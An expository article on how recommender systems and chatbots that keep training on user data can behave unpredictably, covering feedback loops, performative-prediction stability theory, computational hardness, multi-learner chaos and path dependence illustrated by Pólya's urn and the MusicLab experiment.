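# Unpredictable behaviour in systems that keep learning from their users

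## How systems go on learning after release

A neural network is a program that gets most of its behaviour from numbers, called weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, the network makes a prediction about an example, a formula measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, when the model is good enough to use, the developers deploy it by copying the weights onto machines that answer real requests. In the simplest arrangement, those machines use the weights to compute a response, such as a list of videos or a paragraph of text, but never change them.

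Some products stop learning when they are released. But the companies behind recommender systems (the programs that choose which videos, songs and advertisements people see online) and many chatbots keep collecting data from users and training on it. Each update changes what users see, and their responses become data for the next update. Over many updates, a system can come to behave in ways that nobody designed.

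### Locked and adaptive systems

Medical regulators needed terms for this early because they approve a product once and patients then use it for years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, defined locked and adaptive algorithms in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input, and use does not change it. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. It first learns, for instance from new cases added to its training database, and is then updated when the new version goes into service, so the same scan could get different answers before and after the update.

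For systems that learn from users, it is more convenient to define locking by the weights. A locked system's learned parameters stay fixed after release, while an adaptive system's behaviour changes after release because of new data. A product is usually one or the other, but a chatbot with fixed weights that keeps notes on each user and reads them before it answers is harder to classify. Under the FDA's wording, whether it counts as locked depends on whether the notes are part of the input, although the user sees its behaviour change in either case.

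### How new data get in

The most direct way to keep learning is to update the model after every example, which engineers call online learning. *Mutable Low-Rank Sketches for Retrain-Free Recommendation* (2026) describes a very fast experimental recommender. In 95% of cases, a new rating affected its recommendations within 2.5 milliseconds. As 30 batches of about 50,000 ratings streamed in, its prediction error fell from 0.823 to 0.818, while an older method that needed 200 milliseconds reached a lower error of 0.809.

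Large services mostly use a coarser method, training continuously on small batches and releasing new weights on a schedule. *Monolith* (2022) says that at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, training "does not stop" when a model goes live. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, has a similar system for live-stream advertising, with more than 400 million daily users, according to *TAGR* (2026). *Sona Technical Report* (2026), which describes Yandex Music's recommender, gives the most exact timings. New weights go out every ten minutes, and the delay between someone skipping a song and an updated model entering service is 45 minutes at the median and 60 minutes at the 99th percentile.

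Periodic retraining is slower and more orderly. *Temporary Adaptation with Partial Feedback for Long-Term Value Prediction in Live Streaming* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical daily cycle in which the service logs a day of requests, updates the model on them once their outcomes are known, and deploys the result, which stays locked until the next evening. Netflix combines two training schedules, according to *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026). It occasionally runs large training jobs on a long stretch of history, and between them it updates the model daily on a mix of the newest day's data and a sample of older data, so that the model does not lose what it learned before.

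Training on user ratings differs from these methods in that the model learns to produce whatever scores well. The developers turn users' reactions into a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. This training can run at any pace. The coding assistant Cursor gets a new version this way every five hours, according to the company's *Real-time RL for Composer*.

Stored memory lets a system learn about a user without changing its weights. In the simplest form, which *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (2021) sets out, the system stores a list of numbers for each item and represents a user by the average of the lists for everything that user has watched. Watching another video changes the average immediately, without retraining. ChatGPT stores text instead. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking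 Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also drawn on all of a user's past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. OpenAI may also train on chats and saved memories if the user has left the relevant setting on, according to its *Your Year with ChatGPT*. A remark about lunch can therefore affect that user's answers the next day and, much more faintly, everybody's answers after the next training run.

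Adaptive systems learn from user data over very different time spans. MacKenzie (2026), in *Looking Back to the Future*, arranges them by how far back their data goes, from eye-tracking interfaces that adjust to about a second of gaze data to newsfeeds that use months of reading, and criticises most research for being vague about this time span.

Companies have a strong motive not to slow down or switch off learning, mainly because accuracy decays between updates. Zhang and colleagues trained a model up to a given day and then left it alone, and its predictions got worse over the following four days. In *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw the same decay in data from ByteDance, with a sharp recovery at each update. They also found that ten minutes of training there changed more than 10% of the parameters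 in the tables that represent users and items. Yu and colleagues were presenting a faster way to update, so they had reason to stress the harm done by delay, but two separate groups measured the decay.

### What users supply

Users supply some data deliberately, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up, a correction typed to a chatbot or a request to remember an allergy. Much of the rest is behaviour that the service records in passing, such as clicks, skips, purchases and watch time. Most data in music streaming is of this second kind. The Sona team points out that a stream plays on while the listener attends to something else, so the feedback consists of plays, skips and an occasional like.

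The distinction between explicit and implicit signals is less clear than it sounds. Wang and colleagues count pressing play as an explicit signal, along with the thumbs-up, and reserve "implicit" for actions like watching a trailer or opening a details page. But people press play to watch something. Few mean it as an instruction to a training process, and the log doesn't record what they meant.

Someone has to decide what users' recorded behaviour means. In the short-video service that *RECAP* (2026) studied, a view counts as engagement if it lasts more than seven seconds or reaches the end of the video, and any other video shown on screen counts as a negative. This rule records engagement when a viewer stares at a distressing clip for eight seconds, and a negative when a phone call interrupts a favourite comedian after five. Much of this error averages out over millions of views, but it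 would not for a kind of content that reliably keeps people watching for eight seconds without pleasing them.

Some outcomes also arrive late. Zhang and colleagues wanted to predict how long a user would watch a given streamer over the next three days, which can't be known until those days have passed. A common fix is to train on a provisional estimate based on the first day or two.

### Once round the loop

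Netflix's GenPage, which the company has tested on live traffic, makes a good case to follow because one model builds the entire homepage.

The model uses a viewer's history, the device and the time of day to fill the homepage one row or title at a time, always choosing the candidate with the highest estimated value. The viewer then watches something, gives a thumbs-up, or abandons a film after ten minutes. A separate reward system scores every title shown on the page. A series that someone watches in a single night scores higher than ten minutes of a film, and a title that the viewer abandons scores below zero. The daily update then moves the model's weights towards choices that scored well, and the model uses the new weights to build the next homepage.

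The data in this feedback loop are incomplete because viewers cannot show interest in a title that the page never displayed. *Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams* (2018) makes this point about recommenders in general. GenPage also learns to disfavour rarely shown titles, because Wang and colleagues add randomly chosen titles to the training data as negative examples, and a rarely shown title appears far more often as one of these than as a success. They do this to stop the model from recommending obscure titles because of noise in the data, and they describe the effect as a prior in favour of popularity. They also warn that a model trained repeatedly on pages made by its own earlier versions may degenerate. Whether repeated training converges on a stable model is a mathematical question that has been only partly answered.

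### Three sources of change

An adaptive system may behave differently in June than it did in January because of changes outside it, such as shifting tastes, new shows or a hospital starting to see older patients. The FDA, in its glossary of digital health terms, calls this change over time in a deployed model's inputs data drift. It can make a model perform worse, and it happens to locked systems as well as adaptive ones.

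The system can also cause the change itself. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a feedback loop that exists when a decision affects which examples enter the training data. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its decisions create this loop. If every applicant's outcome reached the data regardless of the decision, there would be no such loop, however often the lender retrained. Loops can also run through the makeup of the user base. A voice assistant that understands non-native speakers badly may drive them away, then train on native speakers and get worse for the few others who remain.

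Khritankov (2021), in *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, simulated a housing market to show how a feedback loop can affect a model's measured accuracy. The model estimates house prices from the Boston housing data. Each simulated user either ignores the estimate or, with a set probability, settles on a price close to it. Each new sale replaces the oldest one in the data, and the model retrains after a set number of sales. When most users followed the estimates closely, the model's score on data held back for testing climbed towards a perfect 1.0, because prices had moved closer to the estimates and not because the model had learned more about houses. When fewer than half the users followed the estimates, the score could level off below 1.0 or even fall. The simulated market is simplified, since buyer and seller trust the same estimate, but in other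 systems too, a model's score on an ordinary accuracy test can improve because of the feedback loop.

Users may also steer a system on purpose. Pagan and colleagues use the term "adversarial feedback loops" for cases where people act strategically, based on what they expect the system to do. These loops need not involve an attack. For example, Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, proposes that listeners coordinate their behaviour so that a music service recommends emerging artists more fairly.

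Different causes can produce the same change in the logs. Suppose people watch fewer documentaries this year. They may have lost interest, the homepage may have stopped offering documentaries, or a campaign may have persuaded fans to watch something else. Retraining treats the drop the same way in each case.

### Where a change persists

If a system is trained on a provisional guess that turns out to be wrong, later training on the true answer may not fully remove the effect from its weights. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by keeping two models. The base model learns only from true outcomes. Each day they copy it, adjust the copy on provisional data, use that copy to serve users, and then discard it.

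Stored data can also preserve a change in behaviour. OpenAI tells users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory ChatGPT saved from it. On a larger scale, a company that discards a bad model and trains a new one on the same logs may well get much of the old behaviour back.

These systems also change their users. Pagan and colleagues describe a loop in which news recommendations shift a reader's actual opinions, which engineers cannot reverse by restoring a backup. People who have learned from a model's recommendations to expect a certain kind of video will keep looking for it after the model is replaced, and the new model will learn from their clicks.

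### A history that does not exist yet

The central difficulty fits in one line. Let $w_t$ be the weights of version $t$, let $D_t$ be the data that users produce while that version is in service, and let $U$ be the training procedure. Then

$$w_{t+1} = U(w_t, D_t).$$

An engineer can know the code of $U$ and the first weights $w_0$ exactly, but version 10 also depends on $D_0$ through $D_9$, and none of those data exist at the time of the release test. They will depend on what each version shows people, events in the world, and what users have come to expect by then. Testing $w_0$ thoroughly is worth doing, but it establishes only how $w_0$ behaves.

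Replaying old logs is less useful than it might seem, because they record how people responded to an earlier model. The two-model scheme has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues note that their base model follows the same path it would have followed without the provisional guesses, "for a fixed stream of logged data". In live service the stream isn't fixed, because the temporary copy determines what users see, and their responses become the true data that the base model learns from a few days later.

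In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described feedback loops as a form of technical debt peculiar to machine learning. Technical debt is the future cost of building software in a hurry. They thought direct loops, in which a model influences its own future training data, were awkward but tractable, because engineers can randomise some of the model's choices or keep part of the data out of its reach. They were more worried about hidden loops, in which two systems affect each other through the world. For example, if one program picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews beside them, improving either program changes what people click on in both. The two systems can also belong to different companies, as when a bug in one firm's stock-trading model affects the bidding of a rival firm's model.

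"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" concludes that tests before release cannot show that a system that keeps learning is working as intended, and recommends live monitoring with automatic limits on what the system may do. It also argues that feedback loops are harder to detect when they act gradually, as may happen when a company rarely updates its model, so a long gap between versions does not by itself make a system easier to predict.

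## When repeated retraining settles down and when it does not

The formula $w_{t+1} = U(w_t, D_t)$ does not by itself determine what happens to the model in the long run. Successive versions may converge to one model, alternate between several, or drift without limit. Researchers have been working out conditions for each case since 2020. Their theorems cover much simpler systems than a homepage recommender or a chatbot, but the main quantities in them have plain meanings that also apply to recommenders and chatbots.

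### Models that change their own data

The theory comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For instance, if a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The influence can also make a prediction wrong. When a traffic service predicts an empty road, drivers switch to it and fill it.

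Standard learning theory assumes one fixed source of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. Let $D(w)$ be the distribution of data that people produce while the model with weights $w$ is in service, and let $\ell(z; w)$ be the loss, meaning the size of that model's error on an example $z$. Retraining is then the rule

$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(w_t)}\,\ell(z; w).$$

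The next version is whichever model has the smallest average error on the data that the current version produced. This idealisation assumes that the developers have unlimited data and a perfect training run every time, and that people respond only to the current model and not to earlier ones.

A stable point is a model that this rule leaves unchanged, because no other model has a smaller error on the data that the stable model produces. It is not necessarily the best model to deploy. The best model, which researchers call performatively optimal, has the smallest average error when each candidate is measured on the data that it would itself produce.

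Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show the difference between a stable model and an optimal one. A visible clue $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the model forecasts heads with probability $\frac12 + wX$. The true probability is $\frac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon w X$, where $\mu$ is the effect of the clue and $\varepsilon$ is the effect of the forecast. With squared error, the stable model has $w = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $w = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$ and $X = 1$, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of heads, which is exactly right. The optimal model forecasts 83% when the true chance is about 77%. This exaggeration pushes the coin further towards heads and makes it easier to predict, so the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, call these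 two ways of achieving low error learning and steering; the retraining rule optimises only for learning.

Sometimes no stable point exists. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts one half or less, and 0 whenever it predicts more. No prediction matches the outcome it causes, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Jumps like this arise wherever someone acts on a cutoff. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give the example of schools that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. They cite evidence from Wisconsin that the likelihood of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

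### The condition for settling

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if a single number, $\rho$, is below 1:

$$\rho = \frac{\varepsilon\,\beta}{\gamma} < 1.$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ measures feedback strength by bounding how far the data move when the weights move by one unit. This distance is the earth mover's distance, the least amount of shifting that turns one set of data into another. The smoothness constant $\beta$ bounds how much the slope of the training loss changes when the data or the weights change a little. The curvature $\gamma$ describes how steeply the loss rises on either side of its lowest point. Tilting the loss moves its lowest point much further when the curvature is low, as in a shallow dish, than when it is high, as in a narrow bowl.

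The proof follows two possible current models, $w$ and $w'$, through one round. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the distance between them. That difference in data tilts the training loss by at most $\beta$ times as much, and the tilt moves the lowest point by at most the tilt divided by $\gamma$. If $G(w)$ is the model that retraining produces after $w$, then

$$\|G(w) - G(w')\| \le \rho\,\|w - w'\|.$$

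When $\rho$ is below 1, such a map is a contraction, meaning that every round brings any two histories closer together. There can therefore be only one stable point, and retraining approaches it from any starting model. Ten rounds shrink the gap between two histories about a thousandfold when $\rho = 0.5$, but by only 40% when $\rho = 0.95$.

Where this result applies, an engineer who knew that $\rho$ was 0.5 would not need to know the early versions to predict where retraining settles. But the result depends on its assumptions, and Perdomo and colleagues built examples with $\rho$ at 1 or above in which retraining never settles. They also showed that without curvature in the loss, even very weak feedback can keep retraining from settling. In their example, the loss is linear in $w$, and retraining jumps between the two ends of the allowed range from every starting point except zero.

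They also simulated a lender, using a public credit dataset with 18,357 people. Applicants could adjust three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer to the current model. Retraining settled within a few rounds when adjusting was hard and diverged when it was easy. In a variant where each update took one small training step, no run met that variant's theoretical condition for settling, but those with weak feedback settled anyway. So a value above the threshold removes the guarantee of settling but doesn't prove that a given system will fail to settle.

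The theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the framework by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights. This makes sense because networks with very different weights can give users the same recommendations.

### A feedback loop worked by hand

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a case simple enough to follow with a pocket calculator. A video service predicts how long people will watch a video and promotes the ones with high predictions. Average watch time is then $s + b f_t$. The stable signal $s$ is the part that does not depend on the model, such as the video's quality, $f_t$ is the current prediction, and $b$ is the feedback strength. If the service trains on squared error, the best new prediction is simply this average.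 Suppose it also adds a penalty $r f^2$ to the training loss, which discourages large predictions. The result is

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + b f_t}{1 + r}.$$

The table starts from a prediction of 0 with $s = 1$. A negative $b$ fits self-defeating predictions like the traffic forecast. Here quantities are measured from their usual level, so a value below zero means lower than usual.

| Feedback and penalty | Predictions in rounds 1 to 5 | Long run |
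|---|---|---|
| $b = 0.5$, $r = 0$ | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88, 1.94 | settles at 2 |
| $b = 1.2$, $r = 0$ | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37, 7.44 | grows without limit |
| $b = -1.2$, $r = 0$ | 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49, 1.59 | swings ever wider |
| $b = 1.2$, $r = 0.5$ | 0.67, 1.2, 1.63, 1.97, 2.24 | settles at 3.33 |

Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed value $s/(1+r-b)$ by $b/(1+r)$, so the predictions settle exactly when $|b| < 1+r$. In this model, $\rho$ equals $|b|/(1+r)$. The penalty helps the predictions settle by adding curvature.

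The penalty also causes an error that more data will not fix. In the last row, the model settles on a prediction of 3.33, but the watch time it causes is $1 + 1.2 \times 3.33 = 5$, so the model keeps underestimating by a third.

Hardt answers that many services only need to rank items correctly, not predict exact numbers. If two videos have stable signals of 1 and 2, the penalised model settles at 3.33 and 6.67, so the better video still ranks first. He gets the same result without a penalty by rescaling all the predictions to a fixed total size after each round. However strong the positive feedback, the predictions then come to point in the same direction as the stable signal, unless they started in exactly the opposite direction. This can take many rounds. If clicks are 90% due to the display ranking and 10% due to quality, his bound on the misalignment shrinks by a tenth per round, and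 predictions that start at right angles to the stable signal are within five degrees of it after 30 rounds.

This surprising and rather encouraging result covers strong feedback, which the earlier theorems mostly excluded. It requires that a stable signal exists, and its simplest version also requires $b$ to be the same for every item. Hardt allows $b$ to vary and shows that retraining can still settle, but then each item gets its own rescaling. With the penalty still at 0.5, a mediocre video with $s = 1$ and $b = 1.2$ settles at 3.33, while a better one with $s = 2$ and $b = 0.2$ settles at 1.54. The mediocre video scores higher because its audience responds more to promotion. Whether retraining ranks items by quality in a real service therefore depends on whether promotion helps good and bad items about equally, which the theorem does not establish.

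The same reasoning applies to language models that train partly on text from earlier versions. In Hardt's idealised setting, if a fixed share of each new training set is real text, the model's distance from the real distribution shrinks by that share in every round. A 10% share is enough for the model to converge, but about 35% of the initial distance remains after ten rounds. If the developers keep all the old generated text in the pool, convergence is much slower, but it still happens as long as they add new real text at a constant rate.

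Hardt's recursion can also be used to measure feedback. Each change between rounds is $b/(1+r)$ times the previous one, so $b$ can be calculated from two consecutive changes, even if the system is moving away from its stable point. In the second row of the table, the first two changes are 1 and 1.2, so $b/(1+r)$ is 1.2. The method fails if tastes or the feedback strength change between rounds, because the data don't separate that shift from the effect of feedback, and the operators of a live service can rarely rule this out.

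Older data can help as well. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier versions as well as the latest one. In the recursion with $b = -1.2$ and no penalty, for example, a model trained on an equal mix of the last two rounds goes 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.66, 0.51 and settles near 0.45, because the mix averages out the overshoots. With $b = 1.2$, the same mix only slows the growth. Netflix's practice of blending a day's new data with older data should therefore reduce oscillation more than it reduces self-reinforcing popularity.

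### How hard it can be to find a stable point

When $\rho$ exceeds 1, a stable point may still exist even though plain retraining fails to reach it. A better method might find it, but Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that the problem is PPAD-complete even when $\rho$ is only just above 1. It is therefore very unlikely that any method can find a stable point quickly in every case.

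PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution certainly exists but may be hard to find. The standard picture is a huge maze of one-way corridors, in which each room has at most one way in and one way out. A path that starts in a room with no way in must end somewhere, because the maze is finite and the path can never loop back. But the path may pass through more rooms than any computer could visit, and the rules describing the maze offer no obvious shortcut. "Complete" means that a fast method for this one problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Another complete problem is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. Anagnostides and colleagues think a fast general method is unlikely because decades of work on games had not produced one, though nobody has proved that none exists.

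The threshold is sharp, though how close to 1 the hard cases come depends on the precision required. On the measure of instability that Anagnostides and colleagues use, hard cases already exist at $\rho$ of about 1.07 when the tolerance is 0.001. They give a fast algorithm for values even closer to 1, so the problem becomes hard over a narrow range. They also prove, without any assumption about PPAD, that a method that learns about the system only by retraining on the data from chosen models may need exponentially many rounds.

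This kind of hardness concerns the worst case, meaning that no fast method works for every system above the threshold unless all of PPAD is easy. Many individual systems may still be simple. In the second row of the table, for example, solving $f = 1 + 1.2f$ gives the stable point, −5. The hard cases also use squared loss and a response in which the data shift in proportion to the weights, but they have many weights, each of which must stay within fixed limits. Without those limits, the task would be ordinary linear algebra.

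The theorem also does not predict that a service will oscillate or crash. Below the threshold, a developer can run the retraining rule forward and know that it will settle down. Above it, no equally general method of forecasting is available, so the developer has to study the particular system.

A developer could always increase the penalty until $\rho$ falls below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may destroy the stable points that matter. With $r = 10$, the example in the fourth row of the table would quickly settle at about 0.1, but that result would be of little use.

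### Several models and one population

Most people use several adaptive systems, and each company's model affects the data that the others collect. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies learners that all predict the same outcome, such as hedge funds forecasting a price. Each fund's forecast pushes the price in the opposite direction, in proportion to the fund's influence. The funds all update their weights gradually in the same way, multiplying each weight by a factor that depends on recent errors and then rescaling the weights to add up to 1.

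For a given total influence, the funds converge on the stable point under mild conditions if they take small enough steps. In this model the stable point is unique and optimal. But Piliouras and Yu proved that for any fixed step size, the dynamics become chaotic once total influence is large enough, and total influence can grow that large simply because more funds enter the market.

Their simulation has two features, so one number $p$ describes a model, and the stable value is 0.7. With a total influence of 14 and a step size of 0.05, their update formula takes $p$ from 0.2 to 0.998, then 0.838, 0.394, 0.985 and 0.472, and $p$ was still jumping about after 100 rounds. Near 0.7, each update overshoots by a little more than twice the previous error, much like the recursion with $b = -2.15$. The swings can't keep growing, because $p$ has to stay between 0 and 1, so large swings give way to smaller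 ones. Adding noise to the funds' data did not make the swings settle down.

"Chaos" here means that there is an uncountable set of starting points for which the paths from any two keep coming arbitrarily close together and moving apart again. Even someone who knew the starting point almost perfectly could not forecast the path for long. The definition allows the set to be so thin that a typical starting point lies outside it, although the simulation suggests that this is not the case here. The proof assumes that every fund starts with the same model and uses the same step size, and that there are only two features. It shows that chaos can arise in a very simple market of learners, but not how often it does. A single learner with enough influence can also produce chaos.

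Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, replace total influence with a table of who affects whom. Each entry gives the most that a change in one learner's model can move another learner's next model. The table's spectral radius is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks per round in the long run as it travels through the network. If this factor is below 1, all the learners settle on one joint stable point, wherever they start.

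Suppose a change of one unit in company A's model moves company B's next model by 2, and a change of one unit in B's model moves A's next model by 0.3. A disturbance of size 1 that starts at A reaches B with size 2, returns to A with size 0.6, and after another loop returns with size 0.36. It shrinks by an average factor of 0.77 per round, even though B is very sensitive to A. An older condition, which takes the square root of the sum of the squared sensitivities, gives about 2.02, too large to guarantee that the disturbance dies out. Monitoring only B could be misleading, because the disturbance doubles there before it fades.

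Mahrous and Di Pietro construct noisy systems above the threshold in which every learning method keeps accumulating loss at a steady rate. In these systems, the data look nearly the same in two worlds that call for opposite models, and a learner that picks the wrong model incurs a large loss. The result covers a limited number of rounds, on the order of 100 when the spectral radius is 1.01, and they do not claim that every system above the threshold behaves this way.

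They also admit that the entries are hard to measure. Each describes how a company's training would have changed if a rival had deployed something else, and a shock that hits both companies at once can be mistaken for influence between them. A penalty again helps: *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) proposes estimating each learner's sensitivity from data and setting a shared penalty just high enough to guarantee convergence. This penalty also moves the stable point, and competitors have to agree on it.

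### Stability on average

Farina and Perdomo avoid most of these difficulties by asking for something weaker than a single stable model. Their result applies to any training method with "no regret". Regret is the total loss of every version a company deployed, minus the total loss the best single model would have had on the same data. A method has no regret if its average regret per round goes to zero whatever data arrive. Gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights in small steps, has this property when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, possibly with flat parts) and the steps shrink over time.

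Suppose the company keeps all its versions and picks one at random for each user. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is stable, meaning that on the data it produces, no single fixed model would have had an average loss lower by more than the average regret. With gradient descent, this margin shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds makes it ten times smaller. The proof works because a no-regret guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data, and users reacting to a model are a milder version of such an opponent.

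The theorem holds however people respond. Their reactions can be arbitrarily strong, jump at cutoffs, or depend on every model they have ever seen. The theorem also applies to any number of learners, as long as each uses a no-regret method. Its assumptions are about the training. The loss must be bounded, and the regret guarantees for gradient descent require weights in a limited range and a convex loss, which deep neural networks do not have.

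The example that alternated between 0 and 1 illustrates the result. If the company retrains on all the data so far instead of only the latest round, the predictions go 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and approach 0.5. The squared error per round falls from 1 to about 0.25. But the outcome still flips between 0 and 1 every round indefinitely, so users would not call the system settled.

The theorem is also compatible with chaos, for two reasons. Piliouras and Yu keep the step size fixed, while the guarantees for gradient descent need steps that shrink. And a mixture of versions can be stable on average while the individual versions change erratically. A recommender that has to keep up with new songs and changing tastes can't let its steps shrink to zero, so its developers would have to give up some of the guarantee.

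Farina and Perdomo conclude that common training methods prevent runaway feedback loops. That is fair if "runaway" means that the company always has a reason to switch to another fixed model, but too strong in the everyday sense of the word. In the recursion with $b = 1.2$ and no penalty, predictions limited to between 0 and 10 climb to 10 and stay there. The outcome is then 13, and 10 is the closest prediction the model can make, so the model is perfectly stable.

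### Stable but bad

The capped model is also the worst one available. It is always wrong by 3, for a squared error of 9. A model that predicted 0 would cause an outcome of 1 and have a squared error of 1. Retraining would never choose that model, because a prediction of 1 fits the data it produces better. Predicting 1 then produces data that 2.2 fits better, and so on up to the cap.

Retraining can settle on a bad model even without strong feedback. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems with $\rho$ between one half and 1 where retraining reliably converges to a unique stable point, and that point has the highest error of any model when each model's influence on the data is counted. So predictable retraining can still guarantee a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss has enough curvature and does not react too sharply to the data, every stable model lies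 within a constant times $\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one, so the two are close when feedback is weak. In the coin example, the stable and optimal models merge as the forecast loses its effect on the coin.

A perfectly accurate model can still be bad for the people it affects. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence them, but that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, the bank in the opening example could correctly predict a default caused by the interest rate it charged.

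A company can check for stability by retraining on the data it already has and seeing whether the new model does better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber because nothing in the data contradicts the model. Checking whether some other model would be better is much harder, because people cannot respond to that model until the company deploys it.

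## Why early chance events can become permanent

When feedback is weak enough, retraining leads to the same stable point wherever the system starts, so a chance event in the first week has no lasting effect. With stronger feedback, a system may have many possible long-run outcomes, and small early events can decide which one it reaches, a property called path dependence.

### Pólya's urn

The standard example is an urn that holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, puts it back along with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The mathematician George Pólya introduced the model to study, among other things, the spread of infectious disease.

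The urn starts with one red ball and one blue, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. A second red raises that probability to 3/4, while a blue returns it to 1/2. Multiplying out the probabilities shows that, after any given number of draws, every possible number of reds is equally likely.

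| Draws so far | Possible red shares | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 | 1/4 |

After 98 draws the urn holds 100 balls, and the number of red ones is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 99. The red share also settles, because each new ball is a smaller part of the total. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, states that the share converges with probability 1 to a limit that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. He notes that people in many fields have rediscovered this behaviour, and that economists call it "lock-in".

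An observer can know the rule, the starting balls and the exact probability of every outcome, and still be unable to predict whether the urn will end up 10% red or 90% red. Studying the urn further will not help, because the result depends on random draws that have not happened yet.

The final share gets much easier to forecast as more balls are drawn. If 9 of the 12 balls are red after ten draws, the final share will usually be within about 12 percentage points of 75%. If the share is 75% after a thousand draws, it will usually end within 1.5 points of that. Starting with more balls also makes the final share easier to forecast. An urn that begins with 100 balls of each colour usually ends within 4 points of half red. For an adaptive system, the equivalent is to gather plenty of data before the model starts to influence what users do.

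The urn behaves this way because a draw leaves the red share unchanged on average, so nothing pulls the share back after a lucky streak. Small changes to the rule can therefore change the outcome completely. Pemantle reports a theorem that if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one ball of the other colour, the share always converges to one half, even though this rule seems to make lock-in stronger.

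Despite that theorem, early luck still decides the share in practice, because the one extra ball moves the share towards 50% so slowly that halving the average distance from 50% takes about $10^{150}$ times as many draws. If each draw instead adds three balls of the colour drawn and one of the other, halving that distance takes only four times as many draws.

Reinforcement can also be stronger than in Pólya's urn. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls, so that two reds against one blue give red a probability of 4/5 instead of 2/3. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) describes the result that, from some point on, every draw is then the same colour. This monopoly is predictable, but if the colours start with equal numbers of balls, each is equally likely to be the one that remains.

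### One set of songs, eight histories

Nobody can rerun a real music market to see whether the same songs would become hits again. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built an artificial market, later known as MusicLab, and ran eight copies of it in parallel. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by almost unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and then download it.

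The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. They randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to a group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went into eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each. These participants also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song, a count that started at zero.

Salganik and colleagues compared each song's share of all downloads across every pair of worlds and found that the worlds had diverged. Some difference would have arisen anyway, since a world in the first run recorded only about 17 downloads per song. But the gaps between worlds were larger than the gaps between random halves of the group that saw no download counts, so the counts had made success less predictable. They also made it more unequal. In all eight worlds, the popular songs took a larger share than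 they did when people chose independently.

Better songs still did better on average. Salganik and colleagues defined a song's quality as its popularity in the group without counts, so "quality" here means appeal to that particular crowd. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The ranks of songs of middling quality were the hardest to predict.

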